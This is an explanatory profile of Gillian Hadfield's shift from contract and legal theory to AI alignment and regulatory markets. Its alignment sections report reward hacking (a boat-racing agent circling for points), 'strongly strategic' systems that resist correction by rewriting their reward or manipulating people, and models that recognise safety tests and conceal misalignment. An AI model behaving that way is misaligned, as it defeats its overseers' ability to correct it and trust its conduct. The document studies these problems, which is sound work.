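# Gillian Hadfield's move from law and economics to AI alignment and governance

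## Her work on contracts and law, and how she came to AI

Gillian K. Hadfield is an economist and legal scholar who works on AI alignment, or getting AI systems to act as people want, and on the laws and regulators that AI may need. She is Bloomberg Distinguished Professor of AI Alignment and Governance at Johns Hopkins University. She spent about 25 years studying contracts, courts and the market for lawyers before she turned to AI around 2016. Her AI work includes a comparison of AI reward functions with incomplete contracts, simulations of how groups maintain their rules, a plan for competing private regulators, and proposals to register powerful models and AI agents. Much of this work reuses ideas from her earlier career.

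Hadfield earned a law degree from Stanford in 1988 and a doctorate in economics there in 1990. Paul Milgrom and Kenneth Arrow, both winners of the Nobel prize in economics, were on her doctoral committee. She taught law at Berkeley until 1994, then at the University of Toronto, and from 2001 to 2018 at the University of Southern California, where she was also a professor of economics from 2005. In 2018 she returned to Toronto, where she is from. She was the first director of the university's Schwartz Reisman Institute for Technology and Society from 2019 to 2023, and a senior policy adviser to OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, from 2018 to 2023. She then moved to Johns Hopkins. She also works part-time as a visiting researcher at Google and advises Fathom, a non-profit that promotes AI policy.

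### Contracts with gaps

In economics, a principal-agent problem arises when one party (the agent) is supposed to act in the interest of another (the principal), but the two differ in their goals or in what they know. For example, a client cannot easily tell how hard a lawyer is working, and the lawyer may prefer a longer case. The textbook remedy is a contract that ties pay to results.

The remedy soon reaches its limit because nobody can write down what each side must do in every circumstance. People fail to foresee some circumstances. They foresee others but cannot describe them in terms that a judge could check later, such as whether somebody made a real effort. A contract with such gaps is called incomplete, and practically every contract of any length has them. Hadfield's doctoral thesis, *Commitment and the Design of Long-Term Contracts*, dealt with agreements where this problem is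 acute, because the longer a contract runs, the more surprises arise and the more occasions each side has to wish it had promised something else.

Franchising is one example, which Hadfield wrote about in the *Stanford Law Review* in 1990. Someone who opens a branch of a restaurant chain invests in a site and equipment that are worth little without the brand. The contract leaves many later decisions to the chain, which can change its standards or open a second branch nearby. The branch owner can skimp on quality and rely on the reputation of the other branches. Hadfield argued that courts should treat these agreements as incomplete and fill the gaps by looking at the whole relationship, including the owner's exposure after investing.

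### Two buyers and a seller

If a contract has gaps, somebody has to decide what counts as breaking it. Hadfield's interest moved from contracts to the institutions that make those decisions. She found that scholars in her own field "don't really have much theory of what law is," as she told Patel (2025) in *Interview with Gillian Hadfield*, which took place at an AI conference in 2024.

She developed a theory of law with Barry Weingast, a political scientist at Stanford. In *What is Law?*, Hadfield and Weingast (2011) asked whether law could exist without a government, whereas most economists had treated law as whatever rules a government enforces.

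In their model, two buyers, A and B, deal with the same seller in every period. Each buyer pays a price P in advance for a good worth V, which is more than P. The seller spends c to deliver it properly. Occasionally the seller gets a chance to keep the money without delivering properly, which saves c. There are no police, and no court can order damages. The buyers can respond only by refusing to buy for one period. The seller values a unit of profit next period at a fraction δ of the same profit today.

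Cheating one buyer therefore gains the seller c. If only the victim walks away, the seller gives up one future sale, worth δ(P − c) today. If both buyers walk away, the loss is 2δ(P − c). A lone boycott fails and a joint boycott works whenever

δ(P − c) < c < 2δ(P − c).

Solving each side for c gives the condition in the form Hadfield and Weingast use: δP/(1 + δ) < c < 2δP/(1 + 2δ).

Suppose buyers A and B each pay a seller 100 per period, proper delivery costs 55 per buyer, and the discount factor δ is 0.9. An honest seller earns 171 over two periods. A seller who cheats A in the first period and loses only A's next purchase earns 185.5, so cheating is more profitable. A is protected only if B would also stop buying, because the cheating seller would then earn 145, less than an honest one.

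But B may have no idea whether the seller wronged A. Each buyer judges deliveries by what Hadfield and Weingast call an "idiosyncratic logic", a private way of reasoning that others cannot reproduce at reasonable cost. If A has just reorganised a warehouse, for example, A may start to care about packaging that never mattered before, and see a breach where B sees a trivial complaint. The buyers need an institution that classifies deliveries as wrongful or not wrongful by reasoning they can all follow, so that each knows the verdict and knows that the other knows it. Village elders, a merchants' guild or the United States Supreme Court can do this, and the institution needs no power to punish anyone. Hadfield later called it a classification institution. When a group shares its classifications and enforces them well enough that most people comply, she calls the result a normative social order.

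A verdict alone does not get B to boycott, because chances to cheat are rare enough in the model (their probability is below (V − P)/V) that B would do better this period to keep buying. B joins the boycott to preserve the threat of joint punishment, not out of concern for A. If B stays out, everyone concludes that joint punishment has ended, and B may be the next victim. This gives B a reason to join only if B expects the institution to be useful to B later. Hadfield and Weingast derive the familiar virtues of the rule of law from this requirement. The classifications must be general and impersonal, or B could not count on them to cover wrongs against B. They must be stable, or B could not predict later verdicts from today's. The process must also be open, so that a buyer with unusual needs can get them recognised.

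The result is elegant but limited. The model shows that such an order can last once it exists, but not how one would start. It also depends on there being few buyers. With two, both know that the boycott fails if either stays out. Among a thousand, one absentee hardly matters, so buyers are again tempted to let others do the punishing. Hadfield and Weingast do point to places, including medieval Iceland and Gold Rush California, where order seems to have held without a central enforcer. They also ask whether a system that relied wholly on state coercion would show the legal virtues at all. A commentary in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, puts their position more strongly, as the claim that only private enforcement gives the right incentives for those virtues.

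Field research among the Turkana of Kenya, who take disputes to their elders, has since provided some evidence for the theory. Hadfield described it in Schmidt Sciences' *Community Perspective*, an undated interview from about early 2024. The researchers asked people to imagine that the elders had ordered a goat thief to give the victim three goats, then asked whether they would help the victim collect. People felt much less obligation to help if the elders had broken their own rules by not announcing the meeting in all the villages. The theory predicts this because it treats procedure as part of what makes a verdict worth enforcing. However, the study recorded what people said they would do, which is weaker evidence than observing what they do.

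### *Rules for a Flat World*

Economic growth strains any classification institution. Hadfield gave Patel the example of a bow-maker who stops making bows and spends the day supervising apprentices. The group has always disapproved of people who sit under a tree while others work, and it must now decide whether the bow-maker is doing the same thing. Such questions keep arising in a society that keeps inventing new kinds of work and trade, and it needs institutions that can answer them fast enough.

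In *Rules for a Flat World* (2017), titled in response to Thomas Friedman's bestseller on globalisation, Hadfield argues that legal systems have become too slow, too costly and too local for the economy they serve. She does not conclude that there should be less law. In the Schwartz Reisman Institute's 2020 Q&A on the paperback edition, also titled *Rules for a Flat World*, she pointed out that even Hammurabi's code, famous for "an eye for an eye", mostly deals with matters like compensation for a flooded field. She sees law as a shared platform for getting things done, more like roads or the power grid than a list of prohibitions.

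Hadfield has carried the term "legal infrastructure" from her earlier work into her work on AI. She uses it to mean the rules, institutions, markets and processes that produce and apply law, as distinct from the content of the laws. The meaning has widened over time. Her earlier paper *Law for a Flat World* defined it as the "socially available set of legal materials that economic actors can use". *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) shifts the emphasis to the machinery that makes and implements rules.

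Hadfield argues that the infrastructure falls behind because of limits on who can do legal work. Contract templates, court opinions and litigation habits are by-products of lawyers serving clients, and in the United States professional rules restrict who may do that. Non-lawyers generally may not share in a law firm's profits, and a company may not practise law. As a result, people with the same training keep adding the same kind of material to the common stock. *Response to Comments* describes an imagined firm of graphic designers and lawyers that sells supply contracts people can understand at a glance. The first client would get a better contract, but Hadfield's main aim was to give later lawyers and law teachers a new model to copy.

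In her boldest proposal, which went beyond legal services, private companies would design rules and compete to regulate businesses. Government would license these regulators and check that they met public goals. In Law & Liberty's *Gillian Hadfield on Private Law and Private Regulation*, she used self-driving cars as an example. The public would decide what levels of accidents and congestion to tolerate, and private regulators would look for the best way to stay within them. In 2019, Hadfield made a similar proposal for law itself, with a "superregulator" that would license competing providers of law and legal services. She developed the version for AI companies directly from this idea with Jack Clark, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic.

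Some lawyers objected to the diagnosis. In *The Hadfield Tunnel*, a 2012 reply to the article that preceded the book, Kalis argued that it was absurd to say lawyers face little competition. He headed a firm of 2,000 lawyers that competed for work with hundreds of rivals, and even with its own clients' legal departments. He also found the whole approach hard to reconcile with democracy. Hadfield answered that lawyers can feel competition even when their market isn't competitive, because suppliers in a protected market may fight bitterly over its inflated profits. She judged competitiveness by who may enter the market, with what financing and in what form of business. Her economic argument is the stronger one, but she had thinner evidence that clients were getting poor value. It consisted of surveys of company lawyers, some interviews and data on fees, and she said herself that the claim rested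 mainly on theory.

The remedy is more exposed than the diagnosis. The law professor Michael Simkovic reviewed the book in 2017, and Simkovic (2017), in *Should Venture Capitalists Compete with Law Firm Partners and Judges?*, granted that it was thoughtful but doubted that it would persuade anyone who did not already trust markets over government. His best example is Intuit, the maker of the tax software TurboTax. It successfully lobbied against a plan for the US government to send taxpayers forms already filled in, which would have made much of its product unnecessary. Thousands of small accountants could never have organised a campaign like that. If scattered lawyers have bent the legal system to their advantage, Simkovic asked, what would one dominant legal-technology company do? (LegalZoom, which sells legal documents online, is among the firms that would gain from her reforms. Hadfield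 sat on its legal advisory council from 2011 to 2021.)

Hadfield warns in the book that weak oversight of private regulators could "quickly gobble up the potential benefits". She responds to this problem more fully in the 2026 article. She concedes that a private regulator wants to please the companies that pay it, but says its market share falls to zero if the government finds that it has missed its targets or taken bribes. She thinks capture is probably no more likely than with public regulators and may be less likely. Her argument addresses the regulator that is lenient with its customers, but it does much less to address Simkovic's case, in which a giant company lobbies the government that sets the targets and grants the licences. She accepts that everything depends on that government's ability to regulate the regulators.

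Hadfield took part in one real attempt at reform, serving on the Utah Supreme Court and bar association's task force on regulatory reform in 2018–2019 and then, in 2019–2020, on the task force for implementing it. In August 2020 the court opened a "sandbox", a supervised trial in which businesses with non-lawyer owners could sell legal services. Utah tried only half of the book's programme. It let new suppliers into the market for legal help, but a public office under the court did the licensing and supervision, and no private regulators competed to design the rules. The trial may therefore provide evidence about non-lawyer ownership, but it provides little about how competing private regulators would work.

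### The turn to AI

Hadfield came to AI through her two sons, who were both in computer science. She told Patel that they were her "secret weapon" because she could ask them any stupid question. In 2016 and 2017 she began talking with one of them, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, and then with other members of the AI safety community, which was then small and worried mostly about a future superintelligence. In the Schmidt Sciences interview, she said she had been in the alignment community for seven years, which fits these dates. She does not write code, but she had known the field's basic picture of agents pursuing goals, often against one another, since graduate school.

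Hadfield's first impression of the computer scientists was "holy cow, these folks are all reinventing everything". They were asking how a machine should weigh many people's wishes at once, and economists had worked on adding up welfare for a very long time. In a well-known example, a program learning a boat-racing game scored more points by going round in circles than by finishing the race. Its designers wanted it to win but had rewarded its score. Hadfield recognised the argument that they should have designed the reward better, because economists used to say the same about bad contracts. Economists had since accepted that nobody can design a perfect contract. Much of what she brought to the computer scientists was her field's experience of failing to do so, along with its study of the courts and customs that people rely on when a contract doesn't cover a situation. She and her son developed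 the parallel in a 2019 paper.

Hadfield also applied her theory of legal order to AI. "Human values are not ground truth, they are the equilibrium," she told Schmidt Sciences, objecting to developers who try to load a fixed set of values into a model. If what a group accepts results from people watching, judging and enforcing, as in her model with Weingast, then it shifts, and a machine has to be able to keep up with it. She calls this ability normative competence. By 2018 her interest in AI was shaping her career. She says she moved to Toronto because she was starting to work on AI and could join the Vector Institute, an AI research centre there, and find computer scientists to work with.

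### What she has said about risk

Her statements about the dangers of AI are public positions, and the earliest comes from her recollection about seven years later. She gives no probability or date in any of them, so they cannot serve as a forecasting record.

| When | What she said | Where |
|---|---|---|
| 2016–17, as she recalled it in 2024 | She had no idea whether anyone could build artificial general intelligence (AGI), but on a path to a single superintelligence "we're cooked" | Patel |
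| 2020 | AI poses some of the biggest challenges humanity faces; a learning machine may do things nobody intended and find ways round its restrictions | Schwartz Reisman Institute |
| 2024 | "I don't really worry about rogue AI"; she worries about misuse, and about companies releasing agents with no legal infrastructure for them | Patel |
| 2026 | AI is not "normal technology", and normal legal methods will not be enough to regulate it | Hadfield |

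The remark about being cooked applies the boycott model to an extreme case. In that model, the seller behaves because it needs customers. A lone superintelligence that needs nobody has no customers to lose, and so no reason to respond to humans. Hadfield was more hopeful about AI that needs humans or other AIs ("then I think you're OK"), because agents that depend on one another have a reason to build rules. Her hope looks shaky if AIs need only each other. In her own model, a boycott protects only those whose business the seller would miss, so AIs that had no use for people might build an excellent normative order that excluded humans.

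The 2024 remark may be consistent with her old fear, which was conditional on a single superintelligence. By 2024 she was looking at companies preparing to release large numbers of agents into the economy. That prospect worried her too. In the same answer she spoke of "catastrophic disruption to human societies", and that year she co-authored two papers in *Science*, one on extreme risks and one on advanced artificial agents.

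The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call AI a "normal technology". They expect it to spread gradually, like electricity, and existing institutions to cope. Hadfield's 2026 disagreement with them is mainly over whether institutions will cope. She argues that if AI develops as its builders expect, it will disrupt how legal systems function and bring in economic actors that no court can reach. She takes no side on whether models will escape human control. She notes that Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton think the danger is existential while Yann LeCun thinks the worry is ridiculous, and asks whom governments should believe. She argues that governments have little means of telling at present, because the people best placed to know work inside AI companies and are bound to secrecy.

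## Alignment as an incomplete contract, and simulations of norms

In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to collect a reward. Its designers write a reward function that scores its actions. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018), Hadfield and her son compared that function to a contract. A complete contract would fix an agent's pay for every action in every circumstance, and a perfect reward function would do the same for a machine's reward. They argued that nobody can write either one, so designers should expect a gap between the reward and what people value. They called this gap reward misspecification and described it as "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". They posted the paper in 2018 and published it in the proceedings of a conference on AI and ethics in 2019.

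### Why rewards have gaps

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield pair each standard explanation for incomplete contracts with one for misspecified rewards:

| Why contracts are incomplete | Why rewards are misspecified |
|---|---|
| Nobody can think of every contingency | Nobody can think of every side effect |
| Thinking and drafting cost money | Engineering and design cost money |
| A court could not verify some facts, or nobody can describe them clearly | Nobody yet knows how to make a machine learn some goals |
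| The parties plan to renegotiate | The designers plan to revise the reward |
| The parties expect a third party, such as a court, to fill gaps | The designers expect a third party to fill gaps |
| One side hides information or exploits the wording | Designers hide information from the system, or the system acts to preserve its reward |

Some of these gaps are deliberate. Two firms may leave a term open because a judge will later know more than they do now, a case Hadfield wrote about in 1994. A developer can likewise release a system with a rough reward and improve it later, at the risk of harm in the meantime. The parallel is weakest for strategic behaviour, since designers don't bargain with a machine over its reward.

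A more basic difference is that a human agent has goals before anyone offers a contract, while a machine gets its goals from its designers. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield reply that a conflict begins as soon as a system trains on a reward that differs from what people want. They call a system "weakly strategic" if it scores well on its stated reward at people's expense, as the boat that circled for points did. A "strongly strategic" system would also resist correction by rewriting its reward, altering its hardware or manipulating people.

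In 2018 they called their advice on strongly strategic systems speculative, because nobody knew whether such systems would exist. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026), which Hadfield co-wrote, lists systems that recognise safety tests and sometimes conceal their misalignment. This makes one of the 2018 ideas look more relevant. A misaligned system has more to lose than an aligned one by asking for human input, because people will overrule it more often, so a system's willingness to ask might reveal how aligned it is. But they also noted in 2018 that a clever system could ask only about matters where it has little to lose.

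### Paying for speed and losing care

For weakly strategic systems, the most practical lesson comes from the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, who showed in 1991 that rewarding what is easy to measure can draw effort away from what is hard to measure. For example, teachers paid by test scores may spend less time on creative problem-solving.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the value of a courier's work is speed multiplied by care, and the employer can measure only speed. On flat pay, the courier puts 4 units of effort into each, for a value of 4 × 4 = 16. With a bonus for speed, the courier works harder but puts 10 units into speed and none into care, for a value of 10 × 0 = 0. The employer therefore does better with flat pay than with a bonus for speed, even though speed is the only thing it can measure.

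Similarly, engineers can reward a self-driving car for arriving quickly without crashing, but they can't easily reward it for letting other drivers merge. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that engineers may have to weaken the reward for speed so that a less reliable reward for cooperation has some effect. This helps only if there is some reward for cooperation. A courier on flat pay may still take care out of habit or pride, but without such a reward nothing would make the car cooperate.

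### The robot and the vase

The AI researcher Dario Amodei and colleagues had described a robot that learns to carry boxes across an empty room and later finds a vase in its path. Its reward counts only boxes, so it knocks the vase over. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield asked what would happen if somebody hired a person on the same terms, paying per box and not mentioning vases. The person would walk around the vase. Courts and custom add implied terms to human contracts, and a mover who breaks the vase may have to pay for it, lose the job or feel ashamed.

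A penalty for broken vases would not solve the general problem. The boxes may contain equipment that trauma patients need at once, and then nobody cares about the vase. Or the vase may be sacred, and the patients may believe breaking it will anger the gods and slow their recovery. A human mover predicts what the community would condemn, and can turn to lawyers or courts when unsure.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that any robust solution to alignment will also have to draw on norms outside the reward function. They want a machine that can interpret any community's norms and give negative weight to actions it predicts the community would condemn. They think loading one community's values into the machine is as impossible as writing a complete contract.

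They support the conjecture by analogy and argument, with no theorem or experiment. The motive is the hardest part to transfer, because a robot has no wages or reputation to lose. They propose an artificial counterpart of guilt, a penalty whenever the system predicts that people would judge its action wrongful. But somebody has to design that penalty, and it can go wrong like any other reward. If it depends only on the blame the robot expects to receive, the robot may break the vase when nobody is looking.

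In the interview with Patel, Hadfield faced two objections. The first was that failures like the boat race are ordinary design errors. She agreed that the boat was easy to fix, but said "you can't do that with everything". She added that customers will reject a racing program that doesn't win, but other failures harm people who never bought the product. For instance, if companies delegate pricing to AI agents, antitrust rules may stop working even though each agent does what its owner wants.

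This is a good answer for general-purpose agents, although the vase example is dated. A language model is trained on enough human writing to learn that people dislike broken vases, so a robot that uses such a model might avoid breaking them without being told. But the model's training data can't include a rule that some office adopted last week, and Hadfield's later work concentrates on norms of this kind.

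Patel also suggested that human institutions might be sufficient for alignment but not necessary, and asked whether any theorem ruled out other routes. Hadfield replied that she was not recommending human ways because they are good. Her boycott model treats people simply as agents with goals, so it applies to any group of interacting agents. Her reply explains why a society of people and AI agents would need shared norms, but it is less convincing for a single system whose makers can retrain it or switch it off.

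### Silly rules as a source of information

A machine that learned norms by watching people would find many rules with no obvious purpose. Among the Awá, hunter-gatherers in Brazil, men spend four or more hours a day making and repairing arrows. They smoke even the feathers, use only dark ones, and carry far more arrows than they need. On nine foraging trips they took 402 arrows and used nine. The other villagers make fun of the one man who makes extra-long arrows with bright feathers, and he doesn't socialise with them. An AI that worked out what arrows are for and ignored the group's other rules about them would make good arrows but would break those rules.

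In *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield (2018) call such requirements silly rules, meaning rules that are enforced even though following them doesn't directly affect anyone's welfare. The people who follow them may still care about them deeply. The paper uses a simulation to examine whether a group could benefit from having silly rules.

Each simulated group starts with 100 members. In every round, a member can leave for good, with a payoff of 0, or stay and meet another member. One of the pair is the potential victim of a third party who may break a rule, and the other is a bystander. The third party obeys the rule if the bystander is a punisher and breaks it otherwise. The victim gains 1 if an important rule is obeyed and loses 1 if it is broken, while a silly rule doesn't affect the victim's payoff. Punishers also lose a small amount in every interaction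 to show that they are punishers. Ignoring that loss, members can expect to gain from staying only if more than half the group are punishers, and nobody knows the true share.

Members estimate the share of punishers as α/(α + β), where α counts punishers and β counts non-punishers, each with a starting value that represents past experience. In a settled group the starting values are 30 and 20, which gives an estimate of 60%. To make members less confident in this estimate, the researchers cut the values to 1.2 and 0.8. The estimate is still 60%, but meeting a single non-punisher now lowers it to 1.2/3, or 40%, compared with 30/51, or 59%, in the settled group.

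Silly rules let nervous members learn about one another at little risk. If nine interactions in ten concern silly rules, a member sees about ten potential punishers for every interaction with something at stake. The model adds the silly interactions to the important ones, so members lose only the effort of signalling.

The researchers ran 1,000 groups for each combination of settings. In settled groups, silly rules were only a burden, and groups with more of them shrank and collapsed more often as the burden of signalling grew. In shaken groups where 60% of members really did punish, silly rules helped as long as that burden was small. About 75% of the groups with nine silly interactions in ten still existed after 250 timesteps, with an average of 50 members, while groups with fewer silly rules lost most of their members. When the true share of punishers was only 40%, groups with many silly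 rules collapsed faster, which was better for their members because they were losing by staying.

Much of the argument depends on the assumption that someone who punishes violations of silly rules also punishes violations of important ones. In a town that was strict about hats and relaxed about theft, a newcomer who watched how people enforced the hat rules would be falsely confident that they punished theft too. If the assumption holds, large numbers of machines that ignore silly rules, such as self-driving cars on a highway, might leave people with less evidence that anyone enforces the important ones, a possibility Hadfield-Menell and colleagues raise. They also warn that a machine that can't tell the two kinds of rules apart will compromise on both equally when it can't obey every rule.

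### Silly rules as practice

Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, found a different benefit. Hadfield was again a co-author, with researchers from the AI company DeepMind. The agents are neural networks that receive images of a small world as coloured pixels and start by moving at random. Each population has 12 agents, and eight at a time play episodes of 1,000 steps.

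In the simulation, agents earn 4 points for each berry they eat. Berries come in 24 colours, one of which is poisonous. Starting 100 steps after an agent eats a poisonous berry, it earns only 1 point for each further berry. By then it has eaten many other berries and has little chance of working out which one did the harm. An agent that eats a taboo berry appears to change colour to every agent except itself. Agents can also fire a beam at one another. The target loses 35 points. The shooter loses 20, unless the target has eaten a taboo berry, in which case the shooter gains 15 overall.

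The researchers compared populations with no taboo, with a taboo on the poisonous berry, and with taboos on both the poisonous berry and a harmless one. The agents learned to avoid the poison only in the populations with taboos. After the early stages, those populations also earned more in total, even counting what they lost through punishment.

The comparison between one taboo and two used 15 populations of each kind and divided training into ten periods. Groups with the silly rule had a temporary advantage in the middle of training, earning more in the fourth, fifth and sixth periods (p = 0.0005, 0.003 and 0.022). The first two differences remain significant after correcting for ten comparisons.

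Köster and colleagues' explanation is that agents have to learn to punish offenders before they learn to avoid forbidden berries. Chasing and hitting an offender takes the same skill whatever the offence, so a second taboo gives agents extra practice. They must learn to avoid each colour of berry separately, but this is easier when punishment is quick and reliable. In later training, the agents with two taboos ate fewer forbidden berries in total, although twice as many kinds were forbidden. The researchers also tested trained agents one at a time in a room with a single object. Those from the two-taboo groups were quicker to punish an offender and slower to approach the poison.

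One check gave weaker support. Among the one-taboo populations, those that punished more early on spent much less time poisoned later (r = −0.79). Among the two-taboo populations, the correlation was only −0.39 and could easily be due to chance (p = 0.15). It may have been weaker because nearly all of these populations punished a lot.

An early version, *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (Köster and colleagues, 2020), gives a human example of a useful rule whose purpose people cannot see. Some Latin American groups add ash when they cook maize and generally can't say why. The ash helps the body absorb niacin, which prevents pellagra, a potentially fatal disease.

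The experiment shows that a silly rule can help a group learn, but it doesn't show how such rules arose. The researchers chose the taboos and gave the agents large rewards for enforcing them, and they acknowledge that higher payoffs don't establish why human societies have silly rules. In DeepMind's summary, Koster and colleagues hope that more realistic simulations may one day test a tax code, which would require far more than this simulation of twelve agents eating berries.

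### Normative competence and its rivals

In both simulations the agents get help that a newcomer to a real community lacks. Either they know the rules from the start or offenders change colour. By 2025 Hadfield was putting normative competence, the ability to manage without such help, at the centre of her work. In a talk, *Alignment is social* (Hadfield, 2025), she said that a person dropped into any human community could work out what it accepts without a list of its norms. She wants AI that can do the same.

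Her main target was constitutional AI, in which a model learns to criticise and revise its own answers against a written set of principles. She objected that a constitution makes little sense without courts. Phrases like "due process" have to be vague to last for centuries, and people rely on judges, rules of evidence and ways of settling disagreements to decide what such phrases mean. Her example was an image model that had been instructed not to draw only white men and applied the instruction to German soldiers of 1943. A human illustrator would have asked whether the client was a history professor or Lin-Manuel Miranda, who cast *Hamilton* with actors of colour.

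Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell turn this into a research agenda in *Building AI for the Democratic Matrix* (2026). They distinguish competence, the ability to predict and avoid punishment, from compliance, which means following the norms even when nobody would notice a violation. They would measure compliance by counting all of an agent's punishable acts, including those that nobody punished. This would at least provide a way to score the robot that breaks the vase in secret.

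They also want classification institutions that AI agents can consult. Suppose a retailer's purchasing agent receives a message from a local official who wants it to drop a supplier that opposed the official's re-election. A trade association could set up a body, perhaps including a citizens' jury, to write a standard on political pressure, publish example rulings and answer agents' questions. The agents would also help enforce norms, for example by refusing to deal with firms that flout the law. This is the boycott from Hadfield's model with Weingast, but on a scale that makes mistakes more dangerous. If millions of agents shared a faulty model, an innocent firm could lose most of its customers overnight.

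Kolt and colleagues propose existing law as a more modest source of norms. AI systems could obey the laws that would apply to a human in their place, borrow lawyers' methods for interpreting unclear rules, and copy legal structures such as an employee's duty to ask the employer when instructions are uncertain. Law in a democracy comes from a public process, whereas companies write most of the specifications that AI systems now follow. But designers would still have to decide which country's law applies and what "intent" means for a machine. Kolt and colleagues call legal alignment a "lower bound", and law leaves out most of the dress codes and office customs that normative competence would have to cover.

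There is also a good case for written values, because stated principles make the values in a model easier to audit and revise, as *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) notes. The contrast between written values and Hadfield's approach has also narrowed. Anthropic's 2026 constitution for its Claude models distinguishes rules, which are predictable but can fail in unforeseen situations, from judgment, which can adapt to them.

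Written values are also useful when the local norms are bad. In a company where everyone hides safety defects, an agent that is good at fitting in will hide them too, while one with a fixed commitment to honesty may not. Hadfield can answer that the company belongs to a wider society whose laws forbid hiding defects, but this answer helps less if the wider society has bad norms too.

### A test on language models

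*Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026), which Hadfield co-wrote, tested whether language models have normative competence. A newcomer model had to answer hard exam questions and could do better by seeing how two established models reasoned. Those two shared their reasoning only if the newcomer followed an unstated rule, such as writing "brimble" instead of "because". Otherwise they replied "No response." The researchers made up 48 arbitrary rules so that the newcomer could not have learned them in training.

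A newcomer with only a memory of the last ten debates mostly failed to follow the rule, even when it ran on a frontier model, and its accuracy on the questions stayed below 30%. The team then added "normative modules", extra steps that use a language model to study the others' behaviour and edit the newcomer's answer to fit. These helped considerably, but the results varied with the model and the kind of rule.

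The modules also copied too much. When established models had individual quirks that nobody enforced, the newcomer tended to adopt them along with the rule. In one case the rule required a single symbol, but the module also treated a triangle, the word "side" and the invented word "velmish" as required in every answer. Modules that compared accepted answers with rejected ones, or reasoned about the others' beliefs, copied somewhat less, but still too much.

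Children also copy pointless actions, but they do it less when copying takes more effort. To test whether models would do the same, Wynn and colleagues limited answers to 200 words and introduced quirks that took many words, such as writing a sonnet before answering. The models did not become more selective. With the strongest module model, Gemma 4 31B, both accuracy and rule-following fell by more than half.

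These results support Hadfield's view that reading norms is a separate skill that current training does not reliably provide, but they don't show that alignment depends on that skill. The newcomer was a small model, the questions came from a single dataset, and it is hard to tell from a bare refusal what went wrong. The researchers also deliberately withheld the rules, because stating them would have made this a test of following instructions. Outside the laboratory, a community can often state its rule, and for now that is probably safer than leaving a model to infer it.

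## Regulatory markets and their passage into legislation

Governments often cannot state the rules they want AI companies to follow. A legislature can require hiring software to be fair, but statisticians have several measures of fairness, and no program can satisfy them all at once. In December 2019, Hadfield and Jack Clark posted *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety*, which applied Hadfield's earlier idea of licensed, competing private regulators to AI. The government would decide what results it wanted, and each company would have to hire one of these regulators, which Hadfield now calls regulatory service providers, to work out how to achieve them.

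Hadfield and Clark revised the preprint in 2023 and published it in the law journal *Jurimetrics* in 2026. Clark worked for OpenAI when they started the paper and for Anthropic by the time they finished it, and the scheme would regulate both companies.

### Two deficits

*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) describes a technical deficit in AI law, meaning that the law gives engineers little detail about what a system must do. Under Canada's toy rules, by contrast, a soft toy fails if its fabric, held at 45 degrees, catches fire within a second and the flame travels 127 millimetres in seven seconds or less. Nobody has an equivalent test for whether an AI system is "robust" or "explainable". Most AI laws instead tell companies to manage their own risks, and governments hope that standards organisations will supply the details. But under the AI management standard from the International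 Organization for Standardization (ISO), each business chooses its own objectives, such as fairness, and documents how it pursues them, so the hard decisions go back to the company.

China is a partial counterexample. A 2024 Chinese technical standard requires a chatbot to refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it should refuse and at most 5% of a set it should answer. Hadfield and Clark point out that nobody knows how this affects the quality and cost of the systems. Still, the standard suggests that a government can write precise rules quickly if it is willing to make them crude.

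Leaving the details to engineers creates what Hadfield and Clark call a democratic deficit, because private bodies make choices that belong to the public. This mattered little for screw threads, or even for steam boilers, since everybody agreed that riverboat explosions should be prevented. But people disagree about how much discrimination to risk in return for faster hiring, and in other areas courts, juries and lawmakers decide such disputes. ISO's committees consist mainly of industry experts, most of whom work for companies that will use the standards. The public also has to pay to read them. Hadfield and Clark spent about $2,500 on fourteen AI standards, under a licence that forbade them to share copies.

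### From outcomes to licences

The 2019 preprint used commercial drones as its worked example. A drone relies on AI models to recognise what its camera sees. An attacker can alter a scene so that the model misreads it, which computer scientists call an adversarial attack, perhaps by painting a pattern on a roof that the drone mistakes for a landing pad. Hadfield and Clark returned to the drone example in 2026, this time using drones equipped with face recognition.

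In the later version, the government first sets a required outcome, such as a limit on the likelihood that malicious users can get into the drones' software. Private regulators apply for licences by showing that their methods can keep drones within that limit. The government licenses several of them, and every drone maker must sign up with one. A regulator might require particular security features, check that the software recognises people of all groups equally well, and give the public a way to report problems with drones. The government leaves these choices to the regulator and tests the results, for instance by having experts try to break into the software or data that the regulator is supposed to protect. If they succeed too often, the government can attach conditions to the regulator's licence, or suspend or revoke it, in which case the drone makers have to find another regulator.

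Because every licensed regulator would have to reach the same safety outcome, companies would choose among them by price and efficiency. Hadfield and Clark want a market mainly because they expect it to draw private investment into new ways of testing and controlling AI. They cite a 2024 estimate from Georgetown University that only 2% of AI research deals with safety. They also doubt that public employees would have the incentives to invent these methods, however many good engineers a government hired.

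By 2026 Hadfield and Clark had also worked out a more serious example, the risk that someone uses a frontier model (one at or beyond the most capable level so far released) to make a biological weapon. A government would set a date by which every developer of such models must hire a licensed red team, a group that attacks a model to find its weaknesses. Nobody yet knows how to measure the risk well, so the licence would at first depend on a general principle, that the red team's work must justify "high confidence" that the model does not help terrorists and other non-state groups make listed toxins. A panel of experts would decide what counts as high confidence and add firmer measures as it learned more. Research groups such as METR and Apollo Research already test models for AI companies, and Hadfield and Clark want such groups to answer to a government for the quality of their tests.

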